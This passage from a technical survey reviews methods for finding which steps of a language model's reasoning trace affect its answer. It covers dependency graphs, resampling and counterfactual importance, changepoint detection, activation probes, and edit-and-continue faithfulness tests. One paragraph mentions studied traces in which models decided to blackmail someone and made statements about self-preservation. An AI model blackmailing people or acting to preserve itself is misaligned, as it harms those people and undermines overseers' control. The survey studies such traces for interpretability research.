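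The walk also keeps five of the six steps before S7, so it hardly narrows the search, and it doesn't rank the steps it keeps. Narrowing matters more in real traces, such as those from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which averaged 456 steps on the AIME problems.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, turned a similar walk into a ranking. The final answer starts with a credit of 1, and each step divides its credit among the earlier steps it depends on:

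credit(*i*) = Σ *w*(*i*→*j*) / *W*(*j*) × credit(*j*)

The sum runs over every later step *j* that depends on step *i*. The weight *w* depends on the type of arrow, and *W*(*j*) is the total weight of the arrows into *j*. The weight is highest if *j* needs the earlier step, lower if the earlier step only provides useful context, and zero if *j* only repeats it.

Suppose that S5 depends on both S3 and S4, and S7 depends on S5. S5 then has a credit of 1, and S3 and S4 have 0.5 each. S2 provides only context for S3, but it gets the same 0.5 credit as S3 because S3 has no other source within the trace. S1 also gets 0.5 because it is the count that prompted the check, even though that count is wrong. Zhou and colleagues recognise that a wrong step can support everything after it, so they combine the credit with the change in the probability of the correct answer when each step is added.

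They used the combined score to train a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving larger updates to steps with higher scores. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 81.9%, compared with 79.1% when they shuffled the scores among the steps of each trace. This suggests that the arrows contain some information about which steps are worth reinforcing. But the comparison only measures the model after training, so it can't show whether a high-scoring step changed the answer in the trace where it appeared.

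### Errors with no path to the answer

Lee and colleagues used their graphs to find out what happens to mistakes. A language model judged whether each reasoning step was correct, given the nearby steps it depended on. The researchers then checked whether each erroneous step had a path to the final answer. For three reasoning models on the mathematics and science questions, they report these averages:

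- 79.6% of erroneous steps did not connect to the final answer.
- 6.0% connected to a correct answer.
- 14.4% connected to a wrong answer.

The percentages appear to be unweighted averages over the six combinations of model and dataset. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. The share of errors with no path to the answer ranged from 63.9% for GPT-oss-120B to 89.3% for DeepSeek-R1, both on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model that writes shorter traces, only 33.7% of errors in mathematics had no path to the answer, while 62.7% led to a wrong answer.

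When the researchers reviewed 153 of the supposed errors, they judged 61.4% to be clear errors, 19.0% to be errors to some extent and 19.6% to be correct steps. They also examined 30 erroneous steps that had no path to the answer. A missing arrow explained the lack of a path in only 10% of these. In 40%, the model had switched to another strategy, and in 33%, it had corrected the mistake. Most of the others belonged to an assumption that the model later rejected.

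The main finding also held when GPT-5.1 replaced the Gemini annotators. For DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the share of errors with no path was 89.3% with Gemini and 89.7% with GPT-5.1. However, the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The claim that most errors have no path is therefore more secure than the figures for the other errors.

Other graphs can depend more on the annotator. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of all steps, correct or not, with no path to the final answer. For traces from one of their trained models, that share was 20.7% when Claude Haiku 4.5 drew the arrows and 12.1% when Claude Opus did.

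Lee and colleagues call an error "unused" if no path leads from it to the answer. The label describes only the text, because their annotators read the dependencies from the wording and never removed or replaced an erroneous step to see whether the answer changed. An unused error may therefore still have affected how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model makes a sign error, reaches an absurd result and switches to a second method, which gives the right answer. The error may count as unused because the answer takes no premise from the first method. But without the error, the model might have finished the first method and never tried the second.

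The abandoned text also remains in the model's input, so later steps can use it even if their wording doesn't show it. Conversely, a step with a clear path to the answer may have no effect if the model's answer was already fixed. Lee and colleagues found that their arrows matched a measure of the model's internal dependencies little better than closeness in the text did. The label "unused" is therefore a hypothesis about the model that an experimenter would have to test by intervening on the step.

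Many mistakes don't carry through to the final answer because the models correct them along the way. The models checked intermediate steps about three times as often as finished solutions (19.1 versus 6.1 times per trace), although researchers had mostly studied checks on finished solutions. When a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected step led to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the original step. The paths from these steps to the final answer also come from the text, so they have the same limitation as the error counts.

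### Graphs of mathematical expressions

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *KisMATH*, built graphs from mathematical expressions alone, so they didn't need a language model to judge the arrows. Their program starts at the final answer and looks for earlier expressions that match it, either exactly or by sharing a part, as 4 matches 4 + 5. It repeats the search from each match until it reaches the question. It then discards any expression with no route to the question and reverses the arrows so that they run from question to answer. They built graphs for 1,671 school and competition problems, using solutions by OpenAI's o3 that reached the correct answer.

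The procedure handles the constructed trace badly. S2 contains no expression, so it gets no node. The 19 in S5 matches an exponent in S4, but nothing in S4 matches the question, and the 419,430 in S3 never reappears. Only the answer would remain in the graph. Saha and colleagues had this problem in about 10% of cases and repaired those graphs by hand. They also told o3 to show every calculation, which probably prevented many other gaps.

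Matching can also create too many arrows, because two expressions may contain the same number by coincidence. The graphs for AIME problems averaged about 51 nodes and 567 arrows, or about 11 arrows per node, compared with at most about 2 in ReasoningFlow.

Saha and colleagues tested whether models rely on the expressions in these graphs. They gave 15 open-weight models solutions written by o3 and blocked attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, to every expression in the graph that came from the reasoning. The models became much less certain of the answer. But hiding all the mathematics in a mathematical solution removes most of the useful information, so this result is little evidence of whether the arrows are right.

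On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, hiding the mathematical expressions changed the first token of the answer in 70.9% of cases on average, while hiding everything else changed it in 10.3%. On the harder competition problems, most models showed no significant difference between the two. For Gemma 3 27B on AIME, hiding the words changed the answer more often (38%) than hiding the mathematics (22%). A graph of expressions may therefore capture most of what matters in simple arithmetic, but it misses a lot in harder problems, where the words connect the expressions.

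Saha and colleagues also tested whether models assign higher probability to the paths in the graph. For each path from question to answer, they calculated the probability that a model would write the path's expressions, given the preceding text, and compared it with the probability of the same number of tokens chosen at random from the rest of the solution. In nearly every combination of model and dataset, a large group of paths had higher probabilities than all the random selections. The researchers conclude that the models internally realise a structure similar to the graph.

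The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The random selections excluded the expressions in the graph, so the test compared mathematical expressions mainly with ordinary words. Expressions may be easier to predict simply because they repeat earlier numbers or follow from a calculation. A stronger test would compare correct and incorrect paths through the same expressions.

### Trees of thoughts and labels for single sentences

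*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LCoT2Tree, which uses larger units. A language model first summarises the trace as a numbered sketch of its main steps. A program then cuts the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The language model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch and labels its relation to the previous thought as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. A thought that matches a later step extends the current branch, while one that returns to an earlier step starts a new branch.

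In the constructed trace, S2 to S5 would probably form a single verification thought. The tree would then show that the model checked its first answer, but the tree couldn't separate the decision to use decimal from the arithmetic that followed.

Jiang and colleagues built the trees to predict whether a trace's answer is correct. They trained a graph neural network on trees from five reasoning models' traces. Its predictions were on average 5.63 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on the trace's length alone. The gain reached 15 points on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but was below 2 points on programming problems. The researchers also point out that a well-structured trace can contain a calculation error, and that a model can reach the right answer by guessing.

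*CoT2Graph*, the scheme in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, replaces the tree with a graph whose arrows initially run only forward. Merging repeated steps can then create loops. CoT2Graph predicted correctness up to 2.5 points better than LCoT2Tree on graduate-level science questions. The researchers also identified the nodes the predictor relies on most. For correct traces, these were mainly in the first 20–25% of the steps, which often contained planning. As the paper notes, this explains the predictor, not the language model that wrote the trace. For instance, early planning may be a sign that a problem is easy for the model without being the reason it succeeds.

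The simplest option is to label each step's function without drawing arrows between steps. Bogdan and colleagues used eight functions, including plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation and self-checking. These categories can hide differences that matter for an analysis. Lee and colleagues point out that a sentence inside a long check counts as self-checking whether it plans or calculates, while ReasoningFlow labels planning and calculation differently.

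*ReasonOps* (2026) derived seven functions automatically from 44,662 traces by 12 models. Three language-model judges assigned steps to these categories with 70–76% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Function labels can't connect S2 to S7, but they avoid the errors that accumulate along a chain of arrows. Using them to choose steps for testing would take less work if a step's function predicted its effect on the answer.

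## Resampling a step and its continuations

A path through a discourse graph is a guess about which steps led the model to its answer, and resampling can test it. The experimenter returns the model to a point in its trace, lets it continue many times, and compares the answers it reaches with and without a given step. The model writes the replacement text, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a plausible alternative. The method requires a way to make the model continue a partial trace, but not access to its weights.

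### The procedure

To measure every step of a trace, the experimenter:

1. Generates a trace and splits it into steps.
2. Cuts the trace after each step. From each cut, and from the bare question, the model continues to a final answer many times, for example 100.
3. Records each rollout's answer and the first step the model wrote after the cut.
4. Compares, for each step, the rollouts that start just after it with those that start just before it.

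Each batch of rollouts is used in two comparisons. Rollouts that start just after S1 show what happens when S1 is present and what happens when the model isn't forced to write S2.

To find problems on which a single step could plausibly matter, Bogdan and colleagues ran their 14-billion-parameter model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten that it got right only some of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, 20 in all, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. They analysed only the sentences before the point where over 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, produced similar patterns. Because of how they chose the problems, the results apply to problems that a model solves only some of the time, and steps probably matter less when a model is sure of the answer.

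For the constructed trace, suppose the experimenter runs 100 rollouts from just after S1 ("Five digits of four bits, so 20"), and they all end with the answer 19 or 20. These invented numbers replace the earlier ones, under which the chance of 19 after S1 was 40%.

| What the model does after S1 | Rollouts | End in 19 | End in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks through decimal at once, as in S2 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
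| Writes something else, but checks through decimal later | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Never checks through decimal | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| All rollouts | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Another 100 rollouts start just after S2 ("Let me check through decimal"), and 90 of them end in 19.

### Forced answers

The oldest and simplest measure doesn't let the model continue its reasoning. The experimenter interrupts the trace after a step, appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times per sentence. If *F*ᵢ is the distribution of forced answers after step *i*, then:

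forced-answer importance(S*ᵢ*) = D(*F*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *F*ᵢ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*))

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. The result is measured in nats and is 0 if the distributions are identical. Swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes the value. If an answer occurs under *P* but never under *Q*, the result is infinite, so with a limited number of rollouts the experimenter may have to adjust the counts, for instance by adding a small amount to each.

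Forced answers tend to miss steps that affect the answer only later. S2 contains no arithmetic, so a model forced to answer immediately after it would probably still give 20. The forced answer would change only once the model had written S3 to S5, so the change would be attributed to those steps even though S2 led to them. In the real transcript, forced answers also failed to show the importance of sentence 13, where the model turns to decimal.

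Forced answers are still useful for tracking which way a model leans. In *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had R1-Distill-Llama-8B judge invented criminal cases. They inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of its reasoning and compared the scores it gave to "innocent" and "guilty". This takes one run of the model per sentence and no sampling. The model's lean moved back and forth as it went through the evidence, and sometimes changed considerably in the last few sentences. But the verdict a model would give if stopped can differ from the one it would reach if it kept reasoning.

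### Comparing a step with its replacements

Resampling importance lets the model finish:

resampling importance(S*ᵢ*) = D(answers from just before S*ᵢ* ‖ answers from just after S*ᵢ*)

For S2, the two distributions are 60% and 40% before the step, and 90% and 10% after it:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31 nats

However, 40 of the 100 rollouts from before S2 begin with a check like S2 anyway, so the measure partly compares S2 with itself. Counterfactual importance, which Bogdan and colleagues prefer, discards these rollouts. It keeps only those in which the replacement step, T*ᵢ*, differs in meaning from the original:

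counterfactual importance(S*ᵢ*) = D(answers from just before S*ᵢ*, given that T*ᵢ* differs from S*ᵢ* ‖ answers from just after S*ᵢ*)

That leaves 60 rollouts, of which 24, or 40%, end in 19:

0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = −0.324 + 1.075 ≈ 0.75 nats

The filter matters most for steps that the model nearly always writes. Suppose 95% of rollouts began with the decimal check, and the chances of reaching 19 were still 90% with it and 40% without it. Resampling importance would fall to about 0.003 nats, while counterfactual importance would stay at 0.75. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered measure may overestimate steps that the model keeps reproducing, but in this example it underestimates, by a factor of over 200, the effect of replacing such a step.

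The filter needs a rule for when two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They counted two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their lists was below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of meaning.

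A different threshold could change the scores considerably. If half of the 40 immediate checks used other words, such as "Base 10 should settle it", and fell just below the threshold, the group counted as different would contain 80 rollouts, of which 42 end in 19. S2's score would then drop from 0.75 to 0.46 nats. The filter could also treat different steps as the same, since "So 19 bits" and "So 20 bits" share most of their words.

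When the model nearly always writes the same step, few rollouts may remain after filtering. If 95% of continuations repeat the step, 100 rollouts leave about five for the comparison, and leaving 60 would take about 1,200. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements. With ten replacements, the estimate of a true 40% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so an estimate of 20% or 60% would not be unusual.

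The same rollouts can show how a step affects later steps. The effect is the chance that a sentence like the later one appears when the earlier step is present, minus the chance when a different step replaces it. In one trace, the model calculates how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. After reaching a difference of 89, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", which raised the chance of several later checks by 0.25 to 0.32. The right answer is 90. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and the checks didn't correct the error. A step can therefore affect much of the later reasoning without improving the answer.

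### When the removed content comes back

Counterfactual importance looks only at the sentence that directly replaces the step. In 20 of the 60 rollouts that skip S2, the model checks through decimal later on, yet the measure counts these as rollouts without the check. Counterfactual++ importance, by Macar and colleagues, requires the content to stay away for the rest of the trace:

counterfactual++ importance(S*ᵢ*) = D(answers from just before S*ᵢ*, given that no T*ⱼ* with *j* ≥ *i* resembles S*ᵢ* ‖ answers from just after S*ᵢ*)

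In the example, 40 rollouts qualify, and six of them (15%) end in 19. The score is 0.15 ln(0.15/0.9) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.1) ≈ 1.55 nats, about twice the counterfactual importance.

If the model keeps returning to an idea, few rollouts will lack it. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the content repeatedly:

1. Resample the trace from the target step onwards.
2. Find the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to the target.
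3. If the similarity is above the threshold, add one to a counter and resample again from that sentence.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

The final count is the step's resilience. A remark that the model drops straight away scores 0, while a plan that comes back three times scores 3. In the traces studied, where models decided to blackmail someone, counterfactual importance was similar for every kind of sentence. Counterfactual++ importance was higher for plans and close to zero for statements about self-preservation.

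Unlike counterfactual importance, the stricter measure selects rollouts by what the model wrote later, which is a weakness because that text can depend on how well the attempt was going. For instance, a model that has noticed something odd about the answer 20 may be more likely both to check through decimal and to find the right answer some other way. Excluding every rollout with a decimal check would then exclude many promising ones, and the 15% would partly reflect that selection. Repeated resampling reduces the problem because it keeps the text before the idea returns and replaces only what follows.

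### Advantage

KL divergence measures how much the answers change, but not in which direction. S2 has a resampling importance of 0.31 because it raises the chance of 19 from 60% to 90%. A mistaken step that cut the chance from 60% to 23% would get the same score. The measure also counts shifts among answers other than 19. Suppose a step leaves the share of rollouts ending in 19 at 60%, but lowers the share ending in 20 from 35% to 5% and raises the share ending in 21 from 5% to 35%. Its score would be 0.58 nats, higher than S2's.

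Du and colleagues make both objections, and measure a step by its advantage instead:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the question and the steps so far, and *a* is the next step. *V*(*s*) is the probability that a rollout from *s* reaches a chosen answer, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is that probability once the model has written *a*. For S2 and the answer 19, the advantage is 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30. The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the trace reached. When it is the one the trace reached, the measure is called self-advantage, and in a trace that ends wrongly, the steps that led to the mistake get positive scores.

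Advantage compares a step with the average continuation, including continuations that repeat the step. Du and colleagues prove a simple relation between this and a comparison with other steps only:

*A*ₗₒₒ(*s*, *a*) = *A*(*s*, *a*) / (1 − π(*a* | *s*))

The left side is the leave-one-out advantage, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model writes *a* at that point. For S2, the advantage is 0.30 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50, which equals the difference between 90% with the check and 40% with another step in its place. The researchers didn't measure this version because it would have required a rule for when two steps count as different, like the one in the similarity filter.

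The relation also limits the size of advantage to at most 1 − π, because the leave-one-out version can't exceed 1 in size. A step that the model writes 95% of the time has an advantage of at most 0.05, even if replacing it would always ruin the answer. Advantage is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer depends on a routine step. It is better suited to finding points where a trace could have gone another way.

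Advantages also add up along a trace, because *Q* for one step is *V* for the next. Self-advantages sum to 1 minus the probability at the start. In the example, the advantages from S2 onwards sum to +0.40, including 0.30 from S2. If a model reached the same answer in 97% of rollouts from the bare question, its steps' self-advantages would sum to only 0.03, although one step could still lower the probability and another restore it.

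### Separating real changes from noise

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from the school word problems of GSM8K to the AIME competition. Three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered each problem ten times with thinking mode off. The smallest model also answered the problems from three of the benchmarks with thinking mode on. The researchers sampled 50 rollouts from each cut.

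With 50 rollouts on each side, a comparison of two neighbouring cuts has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 28 percentage points when the probability is near one half. With the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues used, the same formula gives a detectable change of about 20 points. Either design would probably find S2 but miss a step that adds five or ten points.

Testing every step also produces false positives. At the usual 5% significance level, a 144-step trace would give about seven on average even if no step had any effect. Standard corrections for multiple tests make real effects very hard to find. In simulated traces with a single jump of 0.2, tests using one such correction found the right step less than 5% of the time.

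Du and colleagues get around this by assuming that the probability of reaching an answer stays level for a while and then jumps. They look for the jumps, or changepoints:

1. For each cut, count how many of the 50 rollouts reach the trace's own answer.
2. Divide the series of counts into stretches of constant probability. An algorithm called PELT finds the best fit, with a penalty for every boundary. The researchers set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat traces would contain a boundary.
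3. Keep a boundary only if the probability that the jump exceeds 0.1 is at least 95%.
4. Discard it if the data can't place it at one particular step.

They call the steps at the remaining boundaries consequential. The method gains statistical power by pooling rollouts across cuts, since a stretch of 25 cuts contains 1,250 rollouts. Of 17,310 boundaries, 10,061 passed the size test, and 7,563 of those could also be placed at a single step. In simulations, the method found 73% to 77% of jumps of 0.2 and wrongly labelled a step in fewer than four of every 10,000 flat traces.

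The labels also replicated on real traces. The researchers split the rollouts at each cut in half, chose steps using one half and checked them on the other. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps passed, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps chosen by testing each one separately. An analyst who picks the largest spikes from a plot of raw accuracy without such a check will probably pick a lot of noise.

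Assuming sudden jumps also causes errors. When the researchers simulated a steady climb over five steps, the method credited the climb to a single step in 81% of cases. They estimate that 4% to 13% of real traces contain climbs of this kind, with the highest figure for the thinking traces. Each stretch must also contain at least two cuts, so the method can't detect a change that lasts for only one step. In the earlier invented example, it would have missed the harm done by S1, because the chance of 19 fell from 60% to 40% after S1 but rose to 90% after S2.

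### How the number of consequential steps varies

In the smallest model's traces, about 0.5% of steps were consequential with thinking mode on, compared with 1.8% with it off. The traces with thinking were much longer, so the difference per trace is smaller. Du and colleagues counted 2,425 consequential steps in about 1,800 traces without thinking, or 1.3 per trace, and 617 in 731 traces with thinking, or 0.8 per trace. The comparison is only rough because the two sets of problems were different.

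Nearly all responses to AIME problems contained at least one consequential step, but far fewer responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH500 problems did. This is expected if advantages must add up to the gap between the starting probability and 1, because that gap is small on easy problems.

More capable models are also more likely to favour the correct answer from the start. Du and colleagues measured the share of responses in which rollouts favoured the correct answer at every step. Thinking mode raised this share from 24% to 61% for the smallest model. Without thinking, the share was 25% for the smallest model and 39% for the largest. The 1.8% figure therefore describes one small model on one set of problems. A current frontier model would probably have almost no consequential steps on GSM8K, but might have many on a problem at the edge of its ability.

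### What one trace costs

Suppose that the rollouts are about as long as the rest of the original trace. A rollout from an average cut then generates half a trace. The average trace in the study by Bogdan and colleagues had 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so the total is:

144.2 cuts × 100 rollouts × 2,104 tokens ≈ 30 million tokens

That is about 7,200 times the length of the trace. Stopping once the answer has settled reduces the total somewhat, while measuring resilience adds to it. The number of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more cuts and longer rollouts, so a trace ten times as long would need about 3 billion tokens. Forcing 100 answers per sentence, at ten tokens each, would take far fewer, about 144,000.

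Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring, and suggest concentrating rollouts on the most promising positions. In an experiment where Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates, they instead ran just one rollout from each sentence, but generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé. They grouped similar sentences into clusters and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions over each cluster. This gives the average effect of a type of sentence, such as a remark that the candidate is overqualified, but gives little information about any one trace.

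The rollouts in that experiment also showed that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had a tiny effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it. A simple correlation would have made the sentence look decisive, since it appears with a rejection 99% of the time.

### Predicting importance from activations

If a model's activations reveal which steps matter, a small classifier, or probe, could replace most of the rollouts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* describes probes that predict resampling-based importance with "reliable accuracy" using a tiny fraction of the compute. It argues that because probes can predict the importance scores, the scores are more likely to reflect the model's computation than artefacts of the measurement. This rules out pure noise, which no probe could predict on new traces, but not a systematic artefact. A probe could learn,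 for example, which kinds of wording tend to fall below the similarity threshold.

The probes by Nikankin and colleagues, which identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy, predict a different kind of importance. The researchers removed steps from correct traces one at a time, starting with those that seemed to influence later text least. They kept a removal if the model still gave the right answer in at least four of five forced answers and the shortened trace was still fairly probable. The remaining steps made up 18% to 31% of the trace up to the point where the model could answer. This is over ten times the share that Du and colleagues call consequential, partly because a routine calculation can be impossible to remove and still have no advantage.

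These probes pick up more than the wording of a step, because their accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when they used activations from the step alone, without the question and earlier reasoning. The activations also contained information about a step's importance before the model wrote any later steps. But a probe that used one model's activations could predict which steps were important in another model's trace. The probes may therefore detect which steps are necessary to an argument, something any capable reader could represent, rather than how a particular model uses those steps.

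An 80% accurate probe is also less reliable at identifying important steps when they are rare. Nikankin and colleagues tested their probes on equal numbers of important and removable steps. Suppose instead that 1.8% of steps were consequential, and that a probe found 80% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. Only about 7% of the steps it flagged would be consequential. In a trace of 144 steps, it would flag about 30, including two of the two or three consequential ones. The probe would be too inaccurate to decide on its own which steps are consequential, but running rollouts only from just before and just after each flagged step would still take fewer than half the rollouts needed to test every step.

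Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to predict, at the end of each sentence, whether the model has no answer yet, has a provisional one or has settled on its final one. The probe uses only the latest few sentences, so it can run while the model is still writing. JeaniceK and colleagues used probes to predict which verdict the model would give if stopped. Their best probe chose the right side for 95% of sentences in new legal cases but did much less well on other kinds of judgement. Both probes can show where an answer changes or settles, but like the forced answers, they may miss the plan that led to the change.

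### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid rollouts altogether. Their method, AttriCoT, keeps the original trace and measures how much harder each part becomes to predict when an earlier part is missing:

1. Split the question, the trace and the answer into units, such as sentences.
2. Remove one unit and run the model once over the remaining text, without generating anything.
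3. Record the average log probability of the tokens in each later unit.
4. Repeat for every unit, then fit a linear model that predicts each unit's log probability from which earlier units are present.

The linear model for unit *t* is:

log probability of *t* ≈ γₜ + Σ βᵢₜ × (1 if unit *i* is present, otherwise 0)

The coefficient βᵢₜ is the importance of unit *i* for unit *t*. The default version removes one unit at a time, so an ordinary least-squares fit returns only the drop in the log probability of *t* when *i* is missing. The regression adds information only when the experimenter also removes units in pairs, which doubled the computation and improved the results slightly.

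The method scores every pair of units using one run per unit. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, this means reading about 600,000 tokens, compared with generating 30 million, and a model reads text much faster than it generates it.

Wei and colleagues tested the rankings on four models and five datasets. They removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how far the log probability of the target unit fell. AttriCoT did best among methods using similar amounts of compute in 19 of the 20 combinations. For a 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it scored 217, compared with 182 for a sentence-masking method by Bogdan and colleagues and 154 for the best ranking by a prompted language model. But this test favours AttriCoT because both measure almost the same thing, the drop in log probability after a removal.

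This comparison did not include resampling, which would probably score S2 higher than AttriCoT does. When AttriCoT removes S2, the context still contains the decimal value in S3, the powers of two in S4 and "So 19 bits" in S5. S7 is then about as easy to predict as before, so S2 gets little credit for the answer. AttriCoT's scores might still show S2's role indirectly, through a chain from S2 to S3, S5 and S7. Resampling S2 gives it a high score because the model can then continue without ever writing S3.

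*RREDCoT* (2026), which presents a way to divide the reward for a correct answer among the segments of a trace, gives some evidence on whether methods that need less compute can replace rollouts. Scores from removing segments correlated strongly with scores from gradients, which estimate how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its input. However, the paper's own method produced the scores closest to those from rollouts, especially late in the trace, though it generally needs a known solution to the problem. Agreement between two methods that need less compute is therefore weak evidence that either would match resampling. JeaniceK and colleagues also saw little overlap between the sentences identified by different measures in legal reasoning, although they judged this by eye and applied different measures to different models.

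## Editing a step and watching the answer

Resampling can't easily show what would happen if S3 ("It is 419,430") contained a wrong number, because the model chooses the replacement and may almost never make that mistake. An experimenter can instead write the wrong number into the trace. Editing also takes far less computation than resampling, because many experimenters run the model only once per edit.

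Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four tests of this kind and ran them on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue, reworded the start of the reasoning, or replaced all of it with dots. The reasoning changed the answer to over 60% of algebra problems but under 10% of school science questions, and adding mistakes ranked the eight question sets in almost the same order. Rewording left accuracy about the same and dots didn't improve it, which suggests that the benefit came from the meaning of the text, not its exact wording or the extra computation. The reasoning averaged only four sentences. Researchers still use all four tests. For example, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses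 them to compare languages.

### One edit, three outcomes

Suppose an experimenter changes S3 in the constructed trace to "It is 819,430", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The new number lies between 2^19 and 2^20, so it has 20 bits instead of 19. The model can respond in three ways:

- It follows the error. It writes that 2^19 is 524,288 and 2^20 is 1,048,576, concludes "So 20 bits" and answers 20. The model used the value in S3, and the answer depended on it.
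- It silently ignores the error. It writes S4 and S5 as before and answers 19, although 819,430 is larger than both powers of two in S4. The wrong value didn't determine the answer. The model may have worked from the question instead, but it could still rely on S3 when the value there is right.
- It corrects the error. It writes "Wait, 6 times 65,536 is only 393,216, so that is too high", recalculates and answers 19. The model must have read S3 to object to it, but the error didn't reach the answer.

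An experimenter who records only the final answer can't distinguish the last two outcomes, even though the model clearly read S3 in one and may not have used it in the other.

The first outcome is also ambiguous here because S1 already gave 20 as the answer, so the model might take 20 from S1 without using S3. Changing S3 to 1,419,430 would be a better edit, since that number has 21 bits and nothing else in the trace suggests 21. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoided this problem by counting only the answers that their replacement implied.

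The experimenter can also hide the question to find out how a model recovers from an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes this variant because reasoning models often answer correctly despite an error in their trace. If the model gives the correct answer, 19, when it can see the question but answers 20 when it can't, it probably recovered by going back to the question.

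### Errors spread more on hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the edit-and-continue test on Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. They edited a step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the chain of thought, which gave 21,238 continuations.

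The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). On GSM8K, the edits changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On the other two, the edits changed the argument by confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy or denying a factual premise. Claude Haiku, a language model, helped classify the outcomes.

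| Result | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before editing | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Followed the error | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Corrected the error | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Ignored the error | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |

The model followed errors more often on the sets of questions where it was less accurate. However, GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with numerical edits, so either could explain its low rate. Jia and Mu therefore added text edits on GSM8K, such as asserting a wrong number, and numerical edits on the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH. The share of continuations that followed the error was:

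| Edit | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit had more effect on the harder problems, so the low rate on GSM8K was not just due to the numerical edits. On the hard arithmetic, numerical edits misled the model over three times as often as text edits, but on two other BBH tasks, logic expressions and counting objects, they had slightly less effect than text edits. A wrong number seems to have the most effect when the rest of the solution calculates with it.

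Jia and Mu also fitted a regression, and attribute 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of edit. This understates the role of the kind of edit, because the hardest level in the regression contains only numerical edits. Most of the jump to 64.5% is therefore counted as an effect of difficulty.

The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, since the format and the edits were the same for all of them. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. The size of a numerical error made little difference. On the hard arithmetic, adding 1 to a number misled the model in 68.1% of cases, and doubling it misled the model in 66.4%.

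The 40.9% for BBH is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of 60 continuations from the three sets and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The scoring program had sometimes misread answers that were words or letters. The order of the three sets was the same in the manual check, with MMLU at 15% and GSM8K at 0%.

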